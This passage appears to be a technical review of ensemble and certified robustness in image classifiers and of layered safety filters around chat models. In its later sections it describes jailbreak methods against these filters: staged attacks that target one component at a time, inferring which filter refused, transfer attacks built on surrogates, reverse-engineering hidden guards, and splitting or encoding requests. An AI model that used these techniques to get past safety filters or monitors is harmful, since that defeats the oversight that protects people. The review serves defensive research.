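Members trained together also come to depend on each other. Under the strongest attack that Grefenstette and colleagues found, a jointly trained ensemble of four kept just under 50% accuracy, while its members on their own kept between 24% and 44%. One member labelled only 49% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 88% for the ensemble. Such an ensemble is closer to one large model in four parts than to four separate defences. The extra robustness also levelled off quickly. In the tests with 20 attack steps,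 four members did hardly better than two.

Boytsov and colleagues found no benefit when the system picks a member at random instead of averaging. They adversarially trained three networks with quite different architectures, using three strengths of attack. The members averaged 30%, 47% and 52% robust accuracy, and the random ensembles scored 29%, 42% and 47% under AutoAttack. Under a plain PGD attack, the same ensembles scored about 65%, so here too combining models made a standard attack less effective without protecting against a stronger one.

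Adding adversarial training does not fix a weak design either. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. The same concern applies to the highest figures that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported, 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100, which came from adding adversarial training to their ensemble. Zhang and colleagues could not test those models because they had not been released publicly.

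Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly continues in the same direction. *Learning from Peers* (2025) trains three networks together on attacked pictures and reports better robustness than earlier ensemble methods, but each added network considerably increases the computing required. *CEAR* (2026) combines training for diversity with methods that give proofs. Transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed 46% of the time against it, compared with 60% and 97% against two earlier defences. An attacker who can see the models would normally do better than these transferred attacks.

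The most striking recent figures come from outside image recognition. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested systems that classify network traffic as harmless or hostile. Transferred attacks succeeded 56% of the time against ordinary models, 25% against adversarially trained ones and 3% against an adversarially trained ensemble. The drop from 25% to 3% may overstate the benefit of combining models, because the 25% appears to be an average over several kinds of model, whereas the ensemble contains only the kind that was most robust after adversarial training. On the tests' robustness score, where higher is better, ordinary models averaged 0.68, ordinary ensembles 0.74 and single adversarially trained models 0.80. Adversarial training therefore raised the score about twice as much as combining ordinary models did.

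## Image classifiers with proven robustness: combining by cascade and by vote

A classifier that survives one attack may still fall to a better one, as many of the ensembles above did. Certified classifiers offer a proof instead. For each picture, such a classifier returns a label and, where it can, a robustness certificate, which guarantees that no change to the picture up to a fixed size ε alters the label. If F(x) is the label of picture x, the certificate means that for every picture x′,

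‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x)

A certificate covers every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented. A certified label can still be wrong, as when a classifier certifies "dog" for a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

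*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a kind of proof that relies on a limit to how fast a network's output can change. Suppose a network gives each picture a single score, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog", and its design ensures that the score changes by at most K for each unit of change in the picture. If K is 2 and a picture scores 3, any change smaller than 1.5 leaves the score positive. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but often one so large that the proof covers almost nothing. Much of the work therefore goes into designing layers with tight limits.

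Training for certificates also lowers accuracy. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, found that this training restricted their networks so much that many of the internal filters shrank to zero. They responded by building cascades, training each new classifier only on the pictures that the earlier ones could not certify. A cascade tries its classifiers in order and returns the first certified answer, along with its certificate. If none of them can certify an answer, it returns the last classifier's label without a certificate.

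On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2/255 on the change to each pixel value, the best single network either mislabeled or could not certify 46.1% of pictures. The cascade appeared to reduce this to 36.4%, but the error on unaltered pictures rose from 31.7% to 35.9%.

### A label that changes inside the certified region

A certifier is sound if all its certificates are true. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade can issue false certificates even if every classifier in it has a sound certifier.

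The counterexample needs only two classifiers. At picture x, the first classifier certifies "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate. At a picture x′ within distance ε of x, the first classifier still returns "cat", as its certificate for x guarantees, but cannot certify it, because x′ is closer to the point where that classifier's label changes. The cascade then moves on to the second classifier, which certifies "dog". Each certificate is true of its own classifier, but the cascade gives x and x′ different labels, so its certificates for both pictures are false.

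As a numerical example, suppose all pictures lie along a line and ε is 1. The first classifier labels everything below 1.5 "cat" and the rest "dog", so it can certify "cat" below 0.5. The second labels everything above −5 "dog", so it can certify "dog" above −4. The cascade returns a certified "cat" at 0.4 and a certified "dog" at 0.6. Its label changes at 0.5, although neither classifier's label changes there.

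This new boundary lies where the first classifier stops being able to certify pictures. A certificate guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same for nearby pictures, but not that the classifier can certify those pictures too. Yet the cascade chooses whose label to return based on whether a classifier can certify the picture.

### The attack on published cascades

Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released, which contained between two and seven classifiers. The attacker has full access to all of them. For a picture that the cascade labels "cat", the attack first lists the classifiers that give it some other label. It leaves out those that say "cat", because they cannot soundly certify any other label for a picture within ε of the original. For each classifier on the list, the attack uses projected gradient descent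 to search within ε for a picture that this classifier certifies and no earlier classifier in the cascade does. The attack always targets the last classifier, because the cascade returns its label even without a certificate.

Computing certificates at every step is slow, so the attack normally uses the classifiers' scores instead. It raises the target classifier's score for the label that classifier already gives and pushes the earlier classifiers' scores towards a tie. On one MNIST cascade, this shortcut took about four seconds for 32 pictures, while the full computation took more than four minutes. The shortcut left the cascade with 7.7% accuracy, compared with 4.9% for the full computation.

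The table shows six of the fifteen cascades they attacked. "Overall" limits apply to the square root of the summed squared changes, the measure He and colleagues used.

| Data and limit on the change | Best single classifier, certified | Cascade, claimed as certified | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
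| MNIST, 1.58 overall | 43.5% | 75.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 overall | 50.3% | 58.7% | 57.2% |

The attack found a counterexample for 82% to 89% of the pictures that the cascades had labelled correctly and certified on MNIST with a per-pixel limit, but for only 3% to 18% on CIFAR-10. The training method probably explains some of the difference. At the 0.1 limit, one MNIST classifier alone certifies about 95% of the digits, so the later classifiers learned from the few unusual digits left over and may well mislabel ordinary ones. If they do, the attack only has to change an ordinary digit enough that the earlier classifier can no longer certify it.

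Mangal and colleagues go further and conclude that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best member. Their figures support this for MNIST, where seven of the eight cascades scored lower under attack than their best classifier's certified accuracy. But all seven CIFAR-10 cascades scored higher. A stronger attack might still lower those scores, but on this evidence cascading may have made them somewhat more robust, though by less than claimed. The cascade behind the 36.4% figure was not tested because its released version contained only one classifier, but it used the same rule, so that figure is not a valid guarantee either.

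### Why a vote keeps the guarantee

Mangal and colleagues also give a rule that works. Each classifier has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the system returns the label with the most weight behind it, whether or not the votes are certified. For the certificate, let A be the weight of the classifiers that certify the winning label, B the weight of those that certify some other label, and U the weight of all uncertified votes. The system issues a certificate only if, for every other label,

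A > B + U

This is sound because changing the picture by at most ε cannot change any certified vote. The winning label therefore keeps at least A votes. In the worst case, all the uncertified votes go to the same rival, which then has at most B + U votes. Since B + U is less than A, the winning label still wins.

With five equal votes, three certified votes for "cat" outweigh one certified vote for "dog" and one uncertified vote, so the system issues a certificate. If all five classifiers return "cat" but only two can certify it, the system issues no certificate, because the other three could all switch to another label. In the example on the line, the two classifiers certify different labels at 0.4, so A equals B and the vote correctly withholds the certificate that the cascade issued.

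The vote is safe because certificates determine only whether the system adds a guarantee, not which label it outputs. An attacker therefore can't change the label by destroying a certificate at x′. Mangal and colleagues also describe a sound cascade, but it issues a certificate only when more than half of its classifiers certify the same label, so it is effectively a vote.

### What voting costs

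A cascade needs only one classifier to certify a picture, whereas an equal vote generally needs more than half of them to certify the same label. If each of three classifiers certifies a different third of the pictures, a cascade marks every picture as certified and a vote certifies none. Voting can help when the certified sets partly overlap. Mangal and colleagues give an example with 100 pictures and three classifiers that each certify 50. If exactly two classifiers certify each of the first 75 pictures, the vote certifies 75. This is the most it could certify, since the classifiers provide 150 certified votes in total and each picture needs two.

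They never saw such a gain in their experiments. When the six members of one of Wong and colleagues' MNIST cascades voted with equal weight, the vote certified 0.01% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.5% for the best member alone. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99% to 62%. This was a hard test for voting, because Wong and colleagues had trained the members to certify different pictures. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from the training data, nearly all the weight usually went to one classifier. The vote then matched the certified accuracy of the best single classifier in 14 of 15 cases and was slightly lower in the other.

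Mangal and colleagues also trained new classifiers independently on all the data and combined them in threes, but this time the members overlapped too much. Equal voting certified slightly fewer pictures than the best single classifier in most of the eight settings and far fewer in one, where certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 37%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 54% to 57% in that setting, so voting did reduce ordinary mistakes. No classifiers in these experiments were trained specifically to vote together, which they leave to future work.

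### Other sound combinations

Certifying the choice of classifier also removes the cascade's flaw. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines an accurate ordinary network with a smaller certified one and a selector that chooses between them. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extends the design to large networks. The system issues a certificate only if the selector provably keeps choosing the certified network and that network provably keeps its label. The certified size is the smaller of these two limits, so no change to the input within that size can alter the choice or the label.

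Horváth and colleagues obtain both proofs by randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture only slightly alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the copies, the label is safe for any overall change smaller than

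R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. Because the system estimates p from a sample, the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty.

On ImageNet, the ordinary network alone was right on 83.4% of unaltered pictures and certified none. The certified network alone was right on 57.2%, and certified 42.2% correctly against changes of size 1. One setting of the combined system was right on 80.0% and certified 28.2%. This is a much better compromise than either network alone, but most of its correct answers still have no guarantee.

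Designers can also certify an ensemble as if it were one model. *CEAR* applies randomized smoothing to a weighted average of its members' probabilities, giving more weight to members that certify more held-out pictures. The certificate then applies to the combined output, so no rule is needed for merging separate certificates. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of members.

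*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) proves a weaker guarantee for cascades, which holds on average over many pictures. The guarantee requires classifiers that are robust to changes of size 2ε. If a classifier is that robust at the original picture x, it is robust to changes of size ε at any altered picture x′ within ε of x, so the attacker cannot make it decline to answer. An earlier classifier may answer first at x′, but only with the label it gives to x. The cascade can therefore err only if one of its classifiers mislabels x or if none is robust to changes of size 2ε at x.

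Suppose each new classifier is robust in this sense on a share β of the pictures that the earlier ones left over, and mislabels a share e of them when unaltered. With T classifiers, the share of pictures on which an attack can succeed is at most

e/β + (1 − β)^T

With β = 10%, e = 0.5% and T = 30, this is about 9%, so thirty classifiers that are each robust on only a tenth of their pictures could together be robust on more than 90%. But they must be almost perfect on unaltered pictures, including those that the earlier classifiers found difficult. Mangal and colleagues include this design in their criticism of cascades, but their counterexample does not contradict the theorem, which does not certify individual pictures.

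### How much a certificate covers

The false certificates for cascades stood for four years before anyone published the counterexample. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) argues that pen-and-paper proofs are not reliable enough for critical uses, and presents a certifier with a formally verified soundness proof for a simple type of network. For a composite system, such a proof would have to cover the rule for combining the models, because that is where the cascades failed.

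Even a sound certificate covers only small changes of a precisely defined kind. Wong and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 results used a limit of 2/255 per pixel value, a quarter of the usual limit in attack tests. At the usual 8/255, their best single network had a certified accuracy of about 22%. In the ImageNet tests, the overall change of size 1 moves each value by less than one step on the 255-point scale if spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

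Larger networks are improving these figures. Hu and colleagues built single certified networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points over earlier networks of the same kind, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. But these certificates still cover only changes whose total size, measured in pixel values, stays within a set limit. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed that limit without visibly changing the picture. Wong and colleagues called it a major challenge to define which other changes a network should withstand. Defining these changes is even harder for text, where an attacker can reword a whole prompt. The cascades of safety classifiers around language models have no comparable guarantee.

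## Input and output filters around a chat model

Without such a guarantee, testers find out how well a chat model's filters work by attacking them. Usually, an input filter checks the request, the chat model can refuse it, and an output filter checks the model's answer. An attack succeeds only if one prompt gets past all three and still produces a useful answer.

### Early attacks on guarded models

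The first guard models for answers were often second chat models asked whether each answer was harmful. In *PRP*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) attacked systems that filtered outputs this way but did not filter inputs. Existing jailbreaks targeted only the chat model, and the filter caught many of them. One automated attack succeeded on 88% of harmful requests to the open model Guanaco-13B, but on only 14% when a second model, Vicuna-33B, checked the answers. The PRP attack also targets the filter, and it raised the success rate to 91%.

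The attacker in that test could see only the filter's output probabilities. Full access to the filter's weights did not help here, giving a success rate of 83%. Attackers with no access to the filter also often succeeded. When GPT-3.5 checked Llama 2 70B's answers, the success rate of a persuasion-based jailbreak fell from 66% to 0%, but a version that Mangaokar and colleagues had developed on four smaller open models succeeded 80% of the time.

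The PRP paper concludes that guard models add little safety, because its attack always did at least as well against a guarded model as the original attacks did against an unguarded one. But its figures include exceptions. Against Vicuna-33B, the automated attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter, while the PRP version succeeded only 55% to 73% of the time with one. The paper also counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is a generous measure. None of the systems tested checked the prompt, although PRP's prompts look suspicious enough that an input filter could easily have blocked them.

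### A system with two filters

That last point comes from McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI and the UK's AISI. They built an open-source system with an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, a chat model with 14 billion parameters. Each filter scores a text from 0 to 1, and the system blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. McKenzie and colleagues tried six models as filters, all smaller than the chat model, because companies also want their filters to be fast and cheap. The output filter received the answer but not the request, because wording that misled the input filter might have misled the output filter too.

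McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system refused 15% of harmless test queries. If the two filters contributed equally and independently, each blocked about 8%. This setting favours the defender, because a filter that is allowed to block more harmless text also catches more harmful text. With the best filter, the system blocked a request if the estimated probability of harm was above about 5%, and an answer if it was above about 1%. McKenzie and colleagues consider a 15% refusal rate impractically high for most uses. However, the test queries included many that models often refuse by mistake, so the system would probably refuse less than 15% of everyday requests.

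The main test set, ClearHarm, contains weapons-related requests with no plausible innocent purpose. GPT-4o scored the answers, and an attack succeeded only if the answer got top marks for being both specific and convincing. McKenzie and colleagues first tried three ready-made attacks. One rewords the request persuasively, one hides it inside another task, and one makes random changes to the text. Each attack could make many attempts at the same request, and one success was enough.

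| Filter model | Persuasion | Hidden in another task | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with a prompt | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with a prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best filter was Gemma 2, an ordinary chat model given written instructions and a few examples. ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model specifically to detect harmful content, did worse. On StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 harmful requests, the persuasion attack still succeeded 12% of the time against the Gemma 2 system. Many of those requests also have innocent uses, so they are easier to disguise.

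### Attacking one component at a time

None of the ready-made attacks was designed for a system with filters, so McKenzie and colleagues developed STACK ("staged attack"), which prepares a separate part for each component and combines the parts in one prompt. Their attacker could see only the system's replies, but could tell which component had blocked each failed prompt. STACK succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm questions against the Gemma 2 system, which had stopped the persuasion attack every time.

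An attacker who can see which component blocked a prompt needs far fewer tries to defeat the whole system. Suppose the input filter, the chat model and the output filter each fail against one candidate prompt in a hundred, and success against one does not affect success against the others. An attacker who learns only whether the whole prompt worked needs about a million tries on average. An attacker who can see where each prompt failed needs about 300, because they can find wording that defeats the input filter, keep it, and move on to the next component. They have to work in this order because a prompt blocked at the input never reaches the later components, so they learn nothing about those components from it.

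In practice, the attacker didn't need to search for an attack on the chat model, because the ready-made persuasion attack already worked on it. The searches against the two filters took 507 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $1,000. The output filter took 436 of those hours, largely because the attacker could reach it only through the chat model, which had to write an answer for every test. The total leaves out the considerable cost of earlier trials to find good settings. The 71% is the result for the best of four finished attacks, and their results varied widely.

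McKenzie and colleagues ran the target on their own computers. Someone attacking a company's service might find the number of queries a bigger obstacle than the price. The search parameters imply roughly 260,000 checks by the input filter in a single run, and the researchers made 20 such runs. A company that looks for accounts with many blocked requests would almost certainly notice an attack of this size.

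The attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time when Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B replaced the original chat model.

### Transfer from a surrogate system

In a second test, McKenzie and colleagues assumed the attacker could not tell which component had blocked a prompt. They developed the parts for the two filters on a surrogate system and then used them against the Gemma 2 system. The surrogate used Qwen3 as its filter model, with much simpler instructions. This attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm questions. Developing it took only 15 GPU-hours, or about $30, because the attacker could test each surrogate filter directly and see its exact scores. The attack is also much harder to notice, since the target receives at most 40 prompts per question.

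But the attack was easier in this test than it would be in practice. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the most promising candidates by trying them on the target's filters separately. A real attacker in this position could not do that and would have to try pairs of candidates on the complete system. With ten candidates for each filter there are at most a hundred pairs, so the attack would be slower but probably not impossible. The 33% is good evidence that attacks can transfer between filters built on different models, but it is not quite the success rate of an attacker who could not test the filters separately.

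### What protection remained

The staged attack's 71% success rate is well below the 99% that the persuasion attack achieved without filters. Yet the filters blocked little of what the best staged attack produced. When McKenzie and colleagues sent the same prompts to the chat model without filters, the success rate was only slightly higher. Most of the gap arose because the text that got a request past the filters also distracted the chat model, so its answers became less helpful or strayed from the question.

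The filters therefore protected the system mainly by forcing the attacker to add material that interfered with the attack. Mangaokar and colleagues had found a similar conflict in 2024, when the changes that most reliably misled their output filter were also the hardest to pass through the chat model.

This protection may not last. McKenzie and colleagues optimised each part largely on its own, and they suggest that a later version could also account for answer quality. Better chat models may also be harder to distract. Timm and colleagues cite recent research which found that as models become more capable, jailbreaks stop making their answers noticeably worse.

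### How commercial systems revealed the blocking component

McKenzie and colleagues also attacked two commercial systems from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Opus 4's programming interface identified which component had blocked a request. GPT-5's did not, but an attacker could infer this from the system's behaviour. An immediate block pointed to the input filter, and a written refusal pointed to the chat model. If the system stopped an answer halfway or started blocking later requests, a check on the output was responsible.

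The attack on Opus 4 worked for 79 of 100 harmful questions about biological weapons, and for all 100 when the attacker could also reword the questions. GPT-5 gave harmful answers even at its highest reasoning setting. Its slower monitoring flagged the conversation only after the model had finished answering. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses after McKenzie and colleagues reported them.

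These attacks also targeted one component at a time, but they relied much more on human skill than the attack on the open-source system did. The automated search failed against Opus 4's input filter when it started from scratch, because the filter blocked every candidate and there was no indication of which ones were closer to working. The search became useful only after people had found a method that worked some of the time. Anthropic had approved the tests; without that approval, the volume of harmful queries would have got the account banned.

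### Hiding which component refused

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the chat model write the refusal even when a filter has blocked the request. Response times should match too, so the system should run every component even after one has blocked the request. If both measures worked perfectly, the attacker could no longer search for a way past one component at a time.

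In the example above, this raises the number of tries from 300 to a million, or to only about 10,000 if the attacker already has a jailbreak for the chat model, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The measures make a working prompt harder to find, but they don't stop it from working. Someone who got the 71% attack from another person could use it just as successfully against a system that hides which component refuses.

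Equalising response times should take little extra computing, because only blocked requests need it. A bigger drawback is that users may have to wait longer for answers. Many services stream answers, showing them while the model is still writing. If an output filter stops a streamed answer halfway, the attacker can tell that the input filter and the chat model let the request through. To hide this, the company would have to hold back each answer until the filter had checked all of it. Timing differences are also hard to remove completely, as timing attacks on encryption have shown.

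Hiding the source of a refusal does not seem to help much against a well-equipped attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that relies only on whether the system flagged each query. It defeated GPT-5's input filter with 800,000 queries for $210, and the filters that Anthropic had deployed around Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 660,000 queries for $330. On new questions about biological misuse, GPT-5's non-empty answers then averaged 76% on a scale of harmful detail, compared with 0% without the attack.

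Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that people had already found for the chat model. Because the jailbreak worked on the chat model, a refusal almost certainly came from a filter, so disguising its source would have hidden little. They also report that earlier automated methods, including STACK's, become nearly random searches against filters this strong, because almost every query fails.

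The researchers spent months developing their attack and ran it on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. They recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since hundreds of thousands of queries leave an obvious trail. Such monitoring could stop the search for a jailbreak on an ordinary account, but it would do much less against a transferred attack or someone who uses a finished jailbreak only a few times.

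### Keeping the filters private

The other main recommendation is to make it harder for attackers to develop an attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the filters. McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to release their filters or closely related models, and not to offer the filters as separate moderation services. They also suggest building filters from unpublished models or training them on private data, so that they differ from any model an attacker could use as a substitute.

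They did not test this advice, and the older evidence is mixed. PRP succeeded 59% to 88% of the time against GPT-3.5 and Gemini filters that the attacker had no access to. But those filters were general chat models given a short prompt, so we can't infer from this result how well attacks transfer to a filter trained on private data.

Outsiders can also learn much about a hidden filter. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used specially designed prompts to identify which of four open-source filters a system contained, and in several settings they were right every time. An attacker who identifies a public filter can download it and study it with full access. For private filters, *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) trained surrogates to copy the filtering decisions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The surrogates were right about 80% to 87% of the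 time on a type of attack absent from their training data. These figures don't measure how often an attack that gets past the surrogate would also get past the original, because the two may miss different attacks even if they agree on most prompts. Keeping a filter private does at least mean that the attacker has to build a copy first.

A company can also make its filters differ from each other. Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, but McKenzie and colleagues used the same model for both, so their study did not measure how much independence would help. Independence would probably help less against the staged attack, which already has a separate part for each filter. It might help more against transfer attacks, because the attacker would need surrogates that resemble both filters.

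### Closing gaps in what the filters check

Concealment makes attacks harder, but developers can also remove some weaknesses. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two filters that process only text. One blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text and the other blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the same requests sent as images. A filter that also processed images reduced the attack's success rate against the chat model Pixtral-12B from 60% to 2%, while the text-only filters left it at 59% and 61%. McKenzie and colleagues had got past GPT-5's input filter through a gap of this kind. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters also handle common encodings and check the whole conversation, because a user can spread a harmful request over several messages.

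McKenzie and colleagues expect that their transferred attack would fail against a streaming filter, which checks an answer while the model is writing it. The attack works only if the output filter receives the whole answer before deciding whether to block it. The system they built had no streaming filter. But streaming lets the user see the beginning of an answer before the filter stops it, and an attacker might collect enough fragments over many queries to reconstruct most of the answer.

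The 71% is therefore not an estimate for commercial systems. The high refusal rate made the attack harder, but the filters were small and had no specialised training, which made it easier. McKenzie and colleagues also note in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025) that they tested only English-language requests about weapons.

Companies have strengthened their safeguards since then. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their 2026 tests to more than a year of work on layered defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the team's toolkit would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. This estimate does not cover adaptive searches such as those behind STACK and Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Davies also credits the large gains that AISI measured to targeted investment, such as separate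 classifiers and additional training, rather than to more capable chat models.

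## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in deployment

Anthropic's separate classifiers are among the best documented on any commercial chat model, because the company has published test results for four versions. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers, after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the chat model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making tightly restricted chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial training data for the classifiers.

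The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of trying.

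### One classifier that reads the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the chat model to put back together, so the input classifier never received the whole request. They could also make the model disguise its answer. For example, if a pupil tells a homework assistant to present the solution as a cake recipe, with every number as an amount of flour, a filter that reads only the answer has only a recipe to judge.

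Anthropic replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then the answer a few tokens at a time as the chat model writes it, always together with the conversation so far. It needed no special training, because Cunningham and colleagues ran the existing kind of input classifier on the whole exchange.

To compare the versions, Anthropic paid outside attackers up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. The attackers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for one jailbreak that worked on all of them. Language models marked each answer against a list of key details. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak counted as a serious vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

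Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with two classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by about half when Anthropic removed one classifier and gave the remaining classifier more context. Cunningham and colleagues had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so the improvement did not come from blocking more.

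Context may not explain the whole improvement. The old system used a fairly small model to read the answers, whereas the exchange classifier was built on the larger Claude Haiku 3.5 and cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues did not test an equally large classifier that read only the answers. The counts are also small enough that chance could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally secure and the discoveries were independent, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

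Still, the result is some evidence against McKenzie and colleagues' decision to hide the request from their output filter. It suggests that, at least against human attackers, an output filter may lose more from missing that context than it gains from being isolated. A system could use both an exchange classifier and an output-only one, but Cunningham and colleagues chose the simpler design.

### A cascade that saves computing

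The next version was a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and sends the ones it flags, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier about three times its size, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Only the larger classifier can block an answer.

The cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them. If the first stage misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second would miss 5%, the cascade misses between 5% and 6%, depending on how much the misses overlap. Two independent filters that could each block an exchange alone would miss only 0.05%. The cascade produces fewer false refusals, though, because a false alarm in the first stage uses some computing but doesn't block anyone. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

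Attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. So the lightweight first stage did not noticeably weaken the system, and compute use fell by a factor of 5.4. Much of that saving came from updating the larger classifier, which used a third as much compute even without the cascade. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for everything else. The first stage now accounted for about 77% of the compute because it had to read all the traffic, so the obvious next step was to make it more efficient.

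### Reading the chat model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. The activations carry information about the text so far, including whether it is harmful. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that extracts this information. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

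z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, joined across all layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score z of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, a score of 2 to 88%, and a score of −2 to 12%.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the chat model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

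Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless sentences and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token t its own weight in the training loss:

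qₜ = e^(zₜ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ)

Anthropic first averages each score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot cause an alarm. Higher-scoring tokens then get more weight, and a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can therefore give the opening of a harmful conversation a low score with little penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is penalised heavily. This is the right priority for a system in which one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

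Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks when it used all the layers, and more when it used fewer. This was better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as good as the one built on Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

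### Averaging the probe with a classifier

The production version of January 2026 uses the probe as its first stage. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and the system sends exchanges above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −1. The combined score is 2.2 − 0.45 = 1.75, or a probability of about 85%. In the earlier cascade, the result would have depended on the second classifier's score alone, and −1 corresponds to a probability of only 27%. A confident classifier can also outweigh a probe that was only slightly above the threshold.

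Averaging helps more when the components make different mistakes. If two scores have random errors of the same typical size s, and r is the correlation between the errors, their plain average has a typical error of

s · √((1 + r)/2)

With r at 0.9, averaging reduces the error by less than 3%. With r at 0.5, it reduces it by 13%.

The tests on the earlier attacks fit this explanation. Averaging the two external classifiers worked only modestly better than using either one alone, while averaging the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues then compared how the classifiers ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier ranked them less similarly than the two external classifiers did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data.

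A likely reason is that the probe and the external classifier depend on different models. The chat model has to decode a disguised request to answer it usefully, and its activations may reflect the request's meaning even when a smaller external model fails to decode it. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The experiments don't test either explanation directly.

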